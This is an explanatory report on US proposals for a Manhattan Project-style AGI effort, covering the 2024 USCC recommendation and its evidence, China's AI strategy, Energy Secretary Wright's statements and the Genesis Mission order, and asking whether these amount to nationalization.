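# Official calls for a US Manhattan Project for AGI: what was proposed, what followed, and whether it amounts to nationalization

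## The Manhattan Project, AGI and the degrees of state control

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's secret programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942, and private companies and universities did most of the work under contract. American officials now use it as a model for artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. A year later President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that applies AI to science, and likened the mission to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project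 Mindset*, found comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press.

Comparisons to the Manhattan Project can refer to the size and urgency of the wartime effort, or to how the state organized it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, used the first sense. They described a "Manhattan Project-level" AGI effort as having, very roughly, ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, with a government starting it under strategic pressure and expecting results within a few years. They saw no need to gather scientists at a remote government site, since the state could support private firms instead, even covertly, and spread the work across the country. The second sense suggests government command and ownership, and therefore the nationalization of AI companies.

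### AGI, superintelligence and frontier labs

Definitions of AGI agree that it must handle a wide range of cognitive tasks but differ on how well it must perform them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of human abilities such as reading, writing and mental speed, and combines the results into a score, where 100% means AGI.

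The definition of AGI that a government programme chooses determines when it has succeeded, whereas the Manhattan Project had the simpler test of whether a bomb exploded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the AI systems researchers tested in 2024 and 2025 did not meet the well-educated-adult standard, which requires matching such an adult across the full range of abilities. The systems did well on knowledge but badly on some basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories. The same systems might qualify under a looser definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either and that Hassabis's wording leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

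Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Levin and Maas give two reasons to expect it soon after AGI: a machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory, and it might be able to improve itself. They argue that the first state to reach AGI could therefore gain geopolitical dominance, so governments might treat AGI as they once treated the atomic bomb.

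Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Gibbons, who calls them "frontier companies", points out that their chief executives decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Any government that wants AGI has to decide what to do about these companies.

### What advice, orders, statutes and appropriations can do

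The official calls come from bodies with very different powers. The US-China Commission is advisory, so it can study a question and recommend an answer, but it cannot spend money or give orders, and someone else has to act on its advice. The atomic programme also began with a recommendation from an advisory body. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project 2010*, an advisory committee on uranium recommended in November 1939 that the government obtain four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and the first federal money, $6,000, followed in February 1940.

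An executive order is a written directive from the president that can have the force of law. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, its authority must come from the president's own constitutional powers or from a power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it, and courts can review it. Orders mostly instruct officials and agencies, and usually affect private people only indirectly (House committee staff, reprinted in Congressional Research Service, 2001). Franklin Roosevelt used one in June 1941 to create the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that oversaw atomic research before the Army took over. Harry Truman went much further when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize and operate steel mills. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any law authorized the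 seizure, and that the order "cannot stand" (quoted in Hobnob Blog, *From the Congressional Glossary*).

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind companies directly, create an agency or give the president powers he would otherwise lack. Congress may authorize a programme in one law and fund it in another, and the authorization alone provides no money, as the budget analyst Jessica Tollestrup explains.

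The money comes from an appropriation, a provision of law that lets an agency commit and spend public funds for a stated purpose. Officials who sign contracts before Congress has appropriated the money, or for more than it has appropriated, break the Antideficiency Act unless another law permits it. They risk administrative and criminal penalties (Congressional Research Service, 2012). An agency also can't simply move money to a different purpose, because another law restricts each appropriation to the purposes Congress set for it.

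These rules constrained the bomb project less than they would a peacetime programme. In October 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his chief science administrator, that he could find a way to finance the work. Groves, the general who later ran the project, knew that money would be available as long as the White House backed him. Secrecy also kept the project largely out of ordinary politics.

### Degrees of state involvement

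Governments have several options between leaving companies alone and taking them over.

| Degree | What the government does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| State sponsorship | Pays, buys or supplies facilities, while companies own and direct the work | A city pays a private bus company to keep a late-night route running |
| State direction | Compels or forbids particular acts by companies that stay in private hands | A health inspector orders a restaurant to close its kitchen until it is clean |
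| Part ownership | Holds a share of a company alongside private investors | A city owns a third of the company that runs its airport |
| Nationalization | Takes ownership or full control of companies, or of their key assets | A state takes over a private railway and runs the trains itself |
| Single national project | Holds all of the country's work in a field in one government-controlled effort | A state postal service carries every letter, and the law forbids competitors |

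A government can combine several forms of control, for example by paying a company and regulating it at the same time. A minority shareholding may bring dividends without much control. Nationalization need not end competition, because a state that takes over one railway may leave the others running. For AI, nationalization could mean taking the companies, or only their models and computers. A single national project would go further, since no frontier development could continue outside it.

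### Five questions, with the Manhattan Project as the example

The degrees of state control overlap, so this report asks five narrower questions about each proposal: who pays for it, who owns it, who commands it, whether rivals may continue, and who may know about it. Each later section ends with the answers its evidence supports. The answers can differ within one programme, as they did in the Manhattan Project.

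The federal government paid for almost all of the Manhattan Project, spending more than $2 billion, but its money came late. Private foundations funded most of the research in university laboratories in 1939 and 1940. The chemical company Du Pont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, asked for only its costs plus one dollar because it was still sensitive to accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government took years to close the contract and pay the dollar.

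The government owned the large new plants, but the companies that built and ran them stayed private. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster built a plant that separated uranium with magnets, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Union Carbide held another operating contract. The University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The National Academies note that workers in the new plants and laboratories were employed by the contractors, not the government. Some smaller suppliers processed material in their own buildings with their own equipment, while the government kept title to the radioactive material, according to a Department of Energy record.

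Du Pont offered its patents from the work to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war, but it kept its shareholders, its managers and its other business. The state treated landowners more harshly. About 3,000 people had to leave the Oak Ridge site within weeks, and many owners around Hanford went to court for a better price. "Manhattan Project-like" does not by itself mean nationalization. The original relied on private contractors throughout, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept that arrangement. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* describes it as the basis on which private organizations still run its national laboratories.

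The state's role in the Manhattan Project was clearest in who commanded it. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge in September 1942. He worked with a Military Policy Committee drawn from the armed forces and the civilian research office. A small group of senior officials kept authority over broad policy, and Roosevelt approved the major commitments.

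Groves pressed for speed and often left the technical choices to others. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to settle on a reactor design without telling them which to choose. Contractors could also bargain. Du Pont's managers resisted the plutonium job until Groves appealed to their patriotism, then demanded full control of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge, a demand he welcomed. Some Chicago scientists complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of Du Pont. The Army first planned to commission the Los Alamos researchers as officers but settled for a university contract after leading physicists objected.

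The Manhattan Project's power over outside suppliers came from the wartime priority system. An Act of Congress of June 1940 let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones, and manufacturers had to accept any order with a priority rating. According to the Army's history, Manhattan District (1947), the project began in July 1942 with a general rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction, because a higher one might have attracted attention. From September 1942 its staff could give individual orders the emergency rating, AAA, when they could justify it. The general rating reached AA-1 only in July 1944. A valve maker that received a rated order remained a private company but could not choose to serve another customer first, which is what the table calls state direction.

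**May rivals continue?** Roosevelt made the bomb an Army programme and kept the Navy out of its deliberations, but the Navy continued its own atomic research, mainly for submarines, and that research ended up helping the Army's project. Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, worked on a method of enriching uranium that the bomb's planners had passed over. By the spring of 1944 the Oak Ridge plants were in serious trouble. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested that Groves look at Abelson's work, and Groves ordered a plant of 2,142 columns modelled on Abelson's 100.

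No private company was trying to build a bomb, so Groves never had to close or absorb a commercial competitor. The Army had something close to a single national project for the weapon itself, but it got there by creating an industry rather than taking one over. A government that wanted a single AGI project today would face frontier labs with their own models, staff and investors. The Manhattan Project offers little guidance on whether to hire those labs, direct them or shut them down.

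The Army restricted information about the Manhattan Project so tightly that very few people knew the whole plan. Scientists had voluntarily begun to withhold papers on uranium in 1940, and the Army made this secrecy systematic. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the rule of compartmentalization, under which each employee received only the information his task required. Managers divided up blueprints so that no one could work out a plant's purpose from them. Equipment orders barred manufacturers from making and assembling an item in the same place. A June 1943 agreement named the individuals at Chicago and Los Alamos who could exchange information and listed subjects they could not discuss, including production reactors and the timetable. The University of California knew little about the purpose of the laboratory it was running, and many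 employees learned from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima what they had been making.

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that these barriers had delayed the project by eighteen months because people who held related facts could not combine them. His figure is a guess, and he was among the policy's fiercest critics, but more moderate colleagues such as Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, also worried about delay. Project security found no German or Japanese spies, but it did less well against the Soviet Union, then an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents much of the bomb's technical detail from June 1945. The project's counterintelligence staff did not learn of the Soviet espionage at the laboratory until after the war.

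## The 2024 Commission recommendation and its evidence

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024. The first of the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a term it defined. The recommendation is only two sentences and two bullet points long. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give the highest priority rating to the goods that AI depends on.

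### The wording

The Commission wanted Congress both to establish the programme and to fund it, which can take two separate laws.

"Racing to and acquiring" combines two aims. Racing implies a rival, which in a report about China is almost certainly China. When defence ministries talk about acquiring a capability, they usually mean buying it from a contractor, as an air force acquires a bomber. The phrase leaves open whether the government would own an AGI system, hold a licence to use one, or be a customer of the company that built it. The first bullet point introduces a looser aim, "U.S. AGI leadership", which the country could achieve without a government-owned system if an American company reached AGI before a Chinese one.

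The definition is harder to work with. The Commission wrote that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different thresholds. A system that matched competent professionals in all mental work, such as lawyers drafting contracts and radiologists reading scans, would meet the first. To meet the second, it would have to beat the best person alive in every field, which is close to superintelligence. The grammar makes the second half part of the definition, though it could be a prediction about what AGI would go on to do. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a Commission policy analyst, repeated both halves as a single definition sixteen months later. A programme office would need to know which threshold applied before it could say when the work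 was finished.

Agencies usually buy with money that Congress provides a year at a time, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre wants a customer who will commit for longer. Multiyear contracting authority lets an agency agree to buy over several years before Congress has appropriated all the money. The Commission wanted this authority to be "broad" and wanted spending to match the goal of American leadership, but it did not say how much to spend.

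The other bullet point concerns supplies. The Commission wanted a DX rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before all others, for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". That could mean only processors and memory chips, or it could also include the transformers, cooling equipment and generators that every large data centre needs. Wartime planners were sparing with high priority even for the Manhattan Project. Priority also helps less as more orders carry it, so a rating that covered most of the AI industry's purchases would do little to decide which of two AI companies got its chips first.

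The Commission left out much of what Congress would need to draft a bill. It set no budget or deadline and named no lead agency or site. It did not mention safety or alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). It also did not say who would own the results or what would happen to frontier labs that won no contract.

Some of these gaps come from the short format, but other recommendations in the same list are more specific. The Commission wanted a task force on export controls to report to the national security adviser and have its own budget and staff. It wanted intelligence officials to assess within 180 days how well they could detect Chinese preparations for war. A year later, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a government-owned, contractor-operated factory to make drones and other unmanned systems. Similar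 wording in the AGI recommendation would have settled the question of ownership.

### How the proposal reached the list

In July 2024, four months before the Commission's recommendation, The Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The order would also have begun a review of regulations its drafters considered burdensome and created industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The draft had no legal force. The Commission used the same comparison for a single effort to build AGI, and the shared phrase alone doesn't show that the draft influenced it.

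For its whole 2024 report, the Commission held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses. One hearing, on "Current and Emerging Technologies", dealt mainly with technology, and another covered it alongside trade and investment. The other four were about consumer products, China's military plans to counter American intervention, the Middle East, and stockpiling for war. Commissioners also travelled to Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands, but listed no visit to an AI company. By contrast, they prepared for a proposal on quantum computing the following year by visiting technology companies and universities in southern California, according to USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025).

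All 12 members voted to approve the 2024 report and send it to Congress. The report contained 32 recommendations, and the letter to Congress records no separate vote on AGI, so a commissioner with doubts about that proposal could still have voted for the report. The letter also says the members agreed on the ten most important recommendations. These included the AGI proposal, so it had more support than the overall vote alone would show. The Commission did not describe the order of the ten as a ranking, although many readers took the first item to be the most important.

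Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the proposal to Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. He also called energy supply a major bottleneck in training large models and suggested that faster permits for data centres could help. Neither bullet point in the recommendation deals with permits, so his case for the programme depended mainly on his claim about what China was doing.

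### The evidence that China was racing

The summary of the 2024 report's chapter on emerging technologies compares the United States and China on the main ingredients of AI. The Commission judged that the United States and its partners led in advanced chips, and that the United States led in total computing power and the quality of its AI models. It found that each country had some advantages in data. China was advancing quickly and investing heavily, but the Commission described its results across these areas as "mixed success".

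According to the same pages, Xi Jinping, China's leader, hoped that high technology would replace an old growth model based on infrastructure and cheap exports. His government also wanted to stop depending on foreign suppliers and to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. The Commission expected China to use AI in unmanned weapons, military decision-making and what it called cognitive warfare. It also described "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. This suggests that the Chinese state wanted powerful AI and was willing to pay for it. The chapter's summary and key findings do not mention AGI.

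The Commission's best argument for hurrying was that whichever country led in technologies with a first-mover advantage would "tip the balance of power in its favor". If AGI is such a technology, coming second could be very damaging, and the United States might have reason to move fast even if China had no AGI programme. But a government that accepted this argument would still need to know how close its rival was in order to decide how much to spend and what risks to take. Helberg's claim about a race would have answered part of that question if the Commission had supported it with evidence.

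Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, argued on the day of publication that the Commission had not supported Helberg's statement with evidence. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages that recommended racing to build it. He asked why the Commission had left out its evidence if it had good evidence. He did not claim that China had no ambition to build AGI.

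Lovely's own evidence came mostly from what Chinese leaders had said in public. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely found that target only somewhat more optimistic than commercial forecasts for the Chinese market. Some forecasters expect AGI to more than double output per person every year, so he concluded that Chinese planners had ordinary industrial growth in mind. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

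He also found basic mistakes about AI. The Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI launched with a model called GPT-3.5. The Commission described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". It also said that AI models turn algorithms into text and images, which Lovely took to be a garbled version of a consultancy's definition. He thought a body calling for a wartime-scale effort should have had someone who knew the field read the draft. In March 2026 Luong, a member of the Commission's staff, made a similar mistake by calling OpenAI's GPT-5 "ChatGPT-5".

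One reader agreed with Lovely that most people following the question did not think China had been racing. But the reader argued that a 2017 plan revealed almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because so many people had changed their minds about AI since then, and any secret decision to race would probably have been recent. The reader also called the technical mistakes irrelevant, since people can get a model's name wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. Lovely replied that the Commission's failure to produce evidence was itself fairly convincing evidence, and that he had also cited more recent material. He said the mistakes were factual and reflected on the care taken with the whole report.

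The Commission gave no argument for its AGI item, so Congress had to rely on the Commission's expertise. Mistakes such as a wrong product name are a reason to rely on that expertise less, though they do not refute a strategic argument. The muddled definition is more serious because it affects what the programme would try to build.

Lovely's point about missing evidence is partly persuasive. The Commission's job is to report on China, and members who believed in the race had good reason to publish what they knew. But they also received classified briefings, and the Commission puts some of its findings in a classified annex. It may have had evidence it could not publish, though the AGI recommendation gives no hint of this. One commissioner had made the claim publicly, but Congress had no public way to check it.

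### What has emerged since about China's aims

The Commission's own staff later described Chinese policy in a way that fit poorly with Helberg's description. According to Luong, the leading American labs are betting that more computing power will produce transformative systems, while China has focused on open models and fast deployment. Chinese policy treats AI leadership as won "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". In a June 2026 press release, USCC said the two countries were pursuing "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won".

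Part of the earlier confusion may come from translation. Chinese officials use the term 通用人工智能, which English writers often render as "artificial general intelligence". Luong points out that the Chinese word order puts "general" before "artificial", and that in official documents the term means broadly capable AI, without treating human intelligence as the standard. It appears alongside aims such as raising factory productivity and adapting models to particular industries. An English reader who finds "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan may therefore overestimate the planners' ambitions. However, Luong accepts that a broadly capable system might match people in some or all areas, so the distinction has limits.

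The "two loops" in Luong's title are ways a country could gain from this strategy without building the most capable model. In the first, Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Wide use helps the labs improve the next version, which attracts more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. In the second, physical loop, factories, warehouses and robot makers install cheap models, and their machines then produce data that nobody can collect from the internet. Companies use the data to train better models for the same kinds of work. American controls on chip exports make it harder to train large models but do much less to interrupt the collection of industrial data.

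Chinese policy documents support this reading. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI+ Initiative" organized around widespread adoption, with targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. The provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress, and attributes this to constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's priorities. On this view, China was racing, as Helberg said, but toward a different goal from the one he described.

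Spending figures support the same conclusion. Luong cites estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud companies. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. The gap between the largest training runs was even wider. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If Chinese companies were making an all-out attempt at AGI in 2025, they were spending far less on it than American companies spent on AI. These figures might not include a secret state project.

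Low spending could also mean that China wanted to race but could not get the chips. Luong calls it "an open question" whether Chinese strategy reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. If Chinese leaders prefer adoption, the crash programme the Commission proposed would have no Chinese competitor, at least at first. If they have only adapted to a shortage, they might turn to AGI as soon as their own chip makers caught up, and the US government would have lost time if it had waited for proof.

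Whatever China's stated aims, its labs have stayed close behind the American ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an efficient model that performed nearly as well as the best of its time. A year later Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of tests at a quarter of the price. A country can get close to AGI by following the leader, without setting up an AGI programme. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is correct, faster American progress would also speed up China's, and a larger American programme might not widen the lead by much unless it also protected its results.

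At the end of July 2026 Michael Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, led its first delegation to China in seven years to learn more in person. He later complained of a cold reception and said that many of the meetings he had sought did not take place, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The article, from a Shanghai news site, draws on Reuters and is openly hostile to the Commission. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, said in the article that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy and not as a neutral investigator, so it considers it risky to let technology executives talk candidly to the Commission's members. Outsiders still know more about what Chinese officials publish and subsidize than about what they privately intend. None of the accounts published since 2024 describes a Chinese state programme to build AGI.

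### The Commission's 2025 and 2026 reports

The Commission made 28 recommendations in November 2025. One was classified, and none of the 27 public ones called for an AGI programme. AI came up mainly in connection with chips and robots. One proposal would bar companies from selling certain advanced chips to China and allow them only to rent out access through the cloud. Another would create a government task force, under the national security adviser, on robots and other autonomous machines.

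The closest public successor to the AGI proposal concerned quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers. The Commission asked Congress to set a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. This proposal was more detailed than the one for AGI, with a target date, three fields of use (code-breaking and encryption, drug discovery, and materials science), and plans for a new software institute, fellowships and laboratories.

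The Commission was also more open about its evidence for the quantum recommendation than for the AGI one. It wrote that "for the purposes of this recommendation" it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a quantum computer that could break codes, and it thought China was probably hiding its most advanced work. This presumption is not evidence, and it is hard to disprove because it includes secrecy. Still, members of Congress could see that it was a presumption and decide whether they shared it, whereas the AGI recommendation had offered them nothing comparable.

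The Commission did not publicly repeat its call in 2025, but it may not have given up on AGI. The second recommendation on its 2025 key list is classified, and the Commission has disclosed only that it relates to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". That could mean AGI, but it could equally mean chips, cyber operations or something else. Four of the 12 members, including Helberg, had left by then. The other eight, including Kuiken, had all voted for the 2024 report, so turnover can only partly explain why the Commission did not repeat its call publicly.

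By 2026 the Commission's public work on AI was largely about data, chips and Chinese models. In August it published a study of how China collects and trades data. The study found that American AI companies had used nearly all the training material on the open internet, while China was systematically gathering data from businesses and machines that web crawlers can't reach. Kuiken called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation.

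USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. The report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Radio Free Asia has a connection to the Commission, which had urged Congress a year earlier to restore the broadcaster's funding. Its article lists several AI proposals but does not mention an AGI programme. The Commission wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, national security work and systems holding sensitive personal data. It also wanted fuller disclosure of where a model comes from.

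Like the DX rating proposed in 2024, the 2026 chip proposal is meant to put American AI developers ahead of other customers for scarce parts. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed, including capacity for advanced wafers, high-speed memory and packaging. The DX rating would have changed which American orders suppliers filled first, while the 2026 proposal would limit what they could sell to China.

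Others in Congress had moved in the same direction. In its joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and called their distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. One group of its recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". This concern is about whose models businesses use, and a cheap, good American open-weight model would address it better than a more powerful system inside a government programme. The 2024 proposal responded to a different fear, that China would reach AGI first.

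### Who would pay, own and command

The Commission was clear only about funding. The federal government would pay AI, cloud and data-centre companies through contracts, though the text would also allow private investment.

The companies would apparently remain in private hands, since the Commission did not propose that the government buy or seize shares, models or data centres. But contracts can give the government ownership of what it pays for, as they did for the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, and the Commission set no terms on ownership.

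The Commission assigned a task to only one official, the secretary of defense, who would issue the priority ratings. These ratings would amount to state direction of the suppliers that had to put rated orders first. The recommendation gives nobody authority over research at the frontier labs.

Rival companies could continue to operate, since the Commission wrote of "leading" companies in the plural and asked for no merger or ban. A lab outside the programme might still wait longer for its chips while suppliers filled rated orders. The recommendation does not address secrecy, which was among the most distinctive features of the original Manhattan Project. As written, the proposal would have the state sponsor AI companies and direct their suppliers, and it includes no step towards nationalization.

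## The executive orders and statements that invoked the Manhattan Project

The Commission could only advise Congress. Two months after it reported, Donald Trump returned to office with the power to give orders to federal agencies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in his first months in the job, and in November 2025 Trump put the comparison into the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. They applied it to a race between countries, to data centres on government land and to scientific research, but they did not announce a government programme to build AGI in any of these cases.

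### Stargate

At the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced a new company called Stargate alongside the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Stargate planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump offered emergency declarations to help the company build quickly, but no federal money.

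Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that day that, as a share of the economy, the plan was on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. The figures roughly support him. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion was about 1% of American output in 1945, and $500 billion was a little under 2% of output in 2025. But the $500 billion was a target, and the companies still had to raise much of it.

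Of the White House events, the launch of Stargate came closest to the Commission's goal, because OpenAI named AGI in its announcement as something the partners hoped to build. But the government had a far smaller part in Stargate than in the Manhattan Project. Private investors would own the company, and OpenAI would decide what to train in the data centres.

### Wright's "second Manhattan Project"

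Wright compared AI to the Manhattan Project at least five times between February and July 2025. His department grew out of the wartime project and still owns laboratories that the project founded, so the subject was hard to avoid on his tours. On 25 February, at a museum of nuclear history in Albuquerque, New Mexico, he said, "Now we have a second Manhattan Project coming," referring to the fast pace of AI (Grover, 2025).

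Three days later Wright was at Oak Ridge for a joint event with OpenAI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." The Nashville radio station WPLN reported that at a news conference there he called it "Manhattan Project 2" and promised to promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI.

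On 3 April 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered federal land to data-centre developers and said, "The global race for AI dominance is the next Manhattan project" (Department of Energy, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). In July he wrote on X, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project" (The Hill, *Trump Energy secretary*). On 24 July he called the use of department land "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project" (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

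Wright used the Manhattan Project comparison for three different things rather than a single programme. In Albuquerque he meant the speed of a technology, in April a contest between countries, and in late July a supply of land and electricity. A contest between countries has no director, budget or end date, and most of the American competitors in this one are private companies. He consistently wanted the United States to win, and he expected national laboratories and companies to work together to achieve this.

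The Oak Ridge event, hosted by OpenAI and nine national laboratories, gives some idea of what working together meant. More than 1,000 scientists spent the day trying frontier models on their own research problems and judging the answers, which would help the developers improve later models. Government scientists at Oak Ridge in 2025 were testing products that companies had already built for other customers, whereas during the war the government had hired companies to build a weapon it wanted.

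### Federal land for private data centres

The offer of land began under Joe Biden, who signed an order at the end of his term that opened Energy and Defense Department land to data centres (Axios, 2025). Wright's department then listed 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos, and asked developers and energy companies how they would use them. In July 2025 it chose four: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and a closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It had set a target of starting operations at some sites by the end of 2027.

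A year later the department picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a data-centre campus at Paducah. The campus would draw 1.8 gigawatts, about as much as 1.35 million homes. The power company NextEra Energy would build and own the generating plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investment would exceed $100 billion and construction would finish in 2031. The government's large expense at Paducah is cleaning up after decades of uranium work. The department estimates that the cleanup will cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

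The department announced a similar project in March 2026 at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment plant, and in July began negotiating a lease at Savannah River with the engineering contractor Amentum. In this arrangement, the government is a landlord. At wartime Oak Ridge it owned the plants and paid companies to run them, but at Paducah private firms will finance the buildings and sell what they produce. The department can choose its tenants and set lease terms, which gives it some influence over who builds on its land but none over a lab that rents computers elsewhere.

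### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. It has three aims, which the House Republican Policy Committee later summarized as faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. The plan does not propose a government programme to build AGI.

The plan's language is still competitive. It sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, connects this goal to Trump's wish to appear dominant. But a country could pursue dominance by exporting chips and software or building more power plants, and the plan calls for all of these. The closest it comes to government control of frontier computing is recommending that the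 Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access in a national emergency. The companies would have to agree to those terms in advance.

In the plan, the White House promised to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. This led directly to the Genesis Mission, and *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) presented the November order as a step towards keeping the promise.

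### The Genesis Mission order

Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. In section 1 of the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that the country was in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Those terms describe the effort's speed and its size or difficulty, not who owns or directs the work. Trump also credited the Manhattan Project with helping to win the war and providing a basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, which he was about to put to work.

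Section 2 creates the mission to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". The opening section uses a broader phrase, "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could include building better general-purpose models. But nearly all the tasks Trump assigned in the rest of the order are about science, and he did not mention AGI or any level of machine ability the mission should reach.

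Two officials share leadership of the mission. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, carries it out within his department and may appoint a senior political official to run it day to day. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, which brings together the heads of federal departments. Neither has the authority that Groves held over the bomb project. Wright controls his own department's resources, and Kratsios can issue guidance to the other agencies, but they keep their own budgets and legal duties.

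Most of the practical work is in section 3, which tells Wright to set up an American Science and Security Platform. The platform is a shared computer system for researchers. It is meant to combine:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents and other software for planning and analysing research
- simulation and design tools
- foundation models for particular sciences
- government, company and open datasets
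- laboratory and factory equipment that AI can help to run

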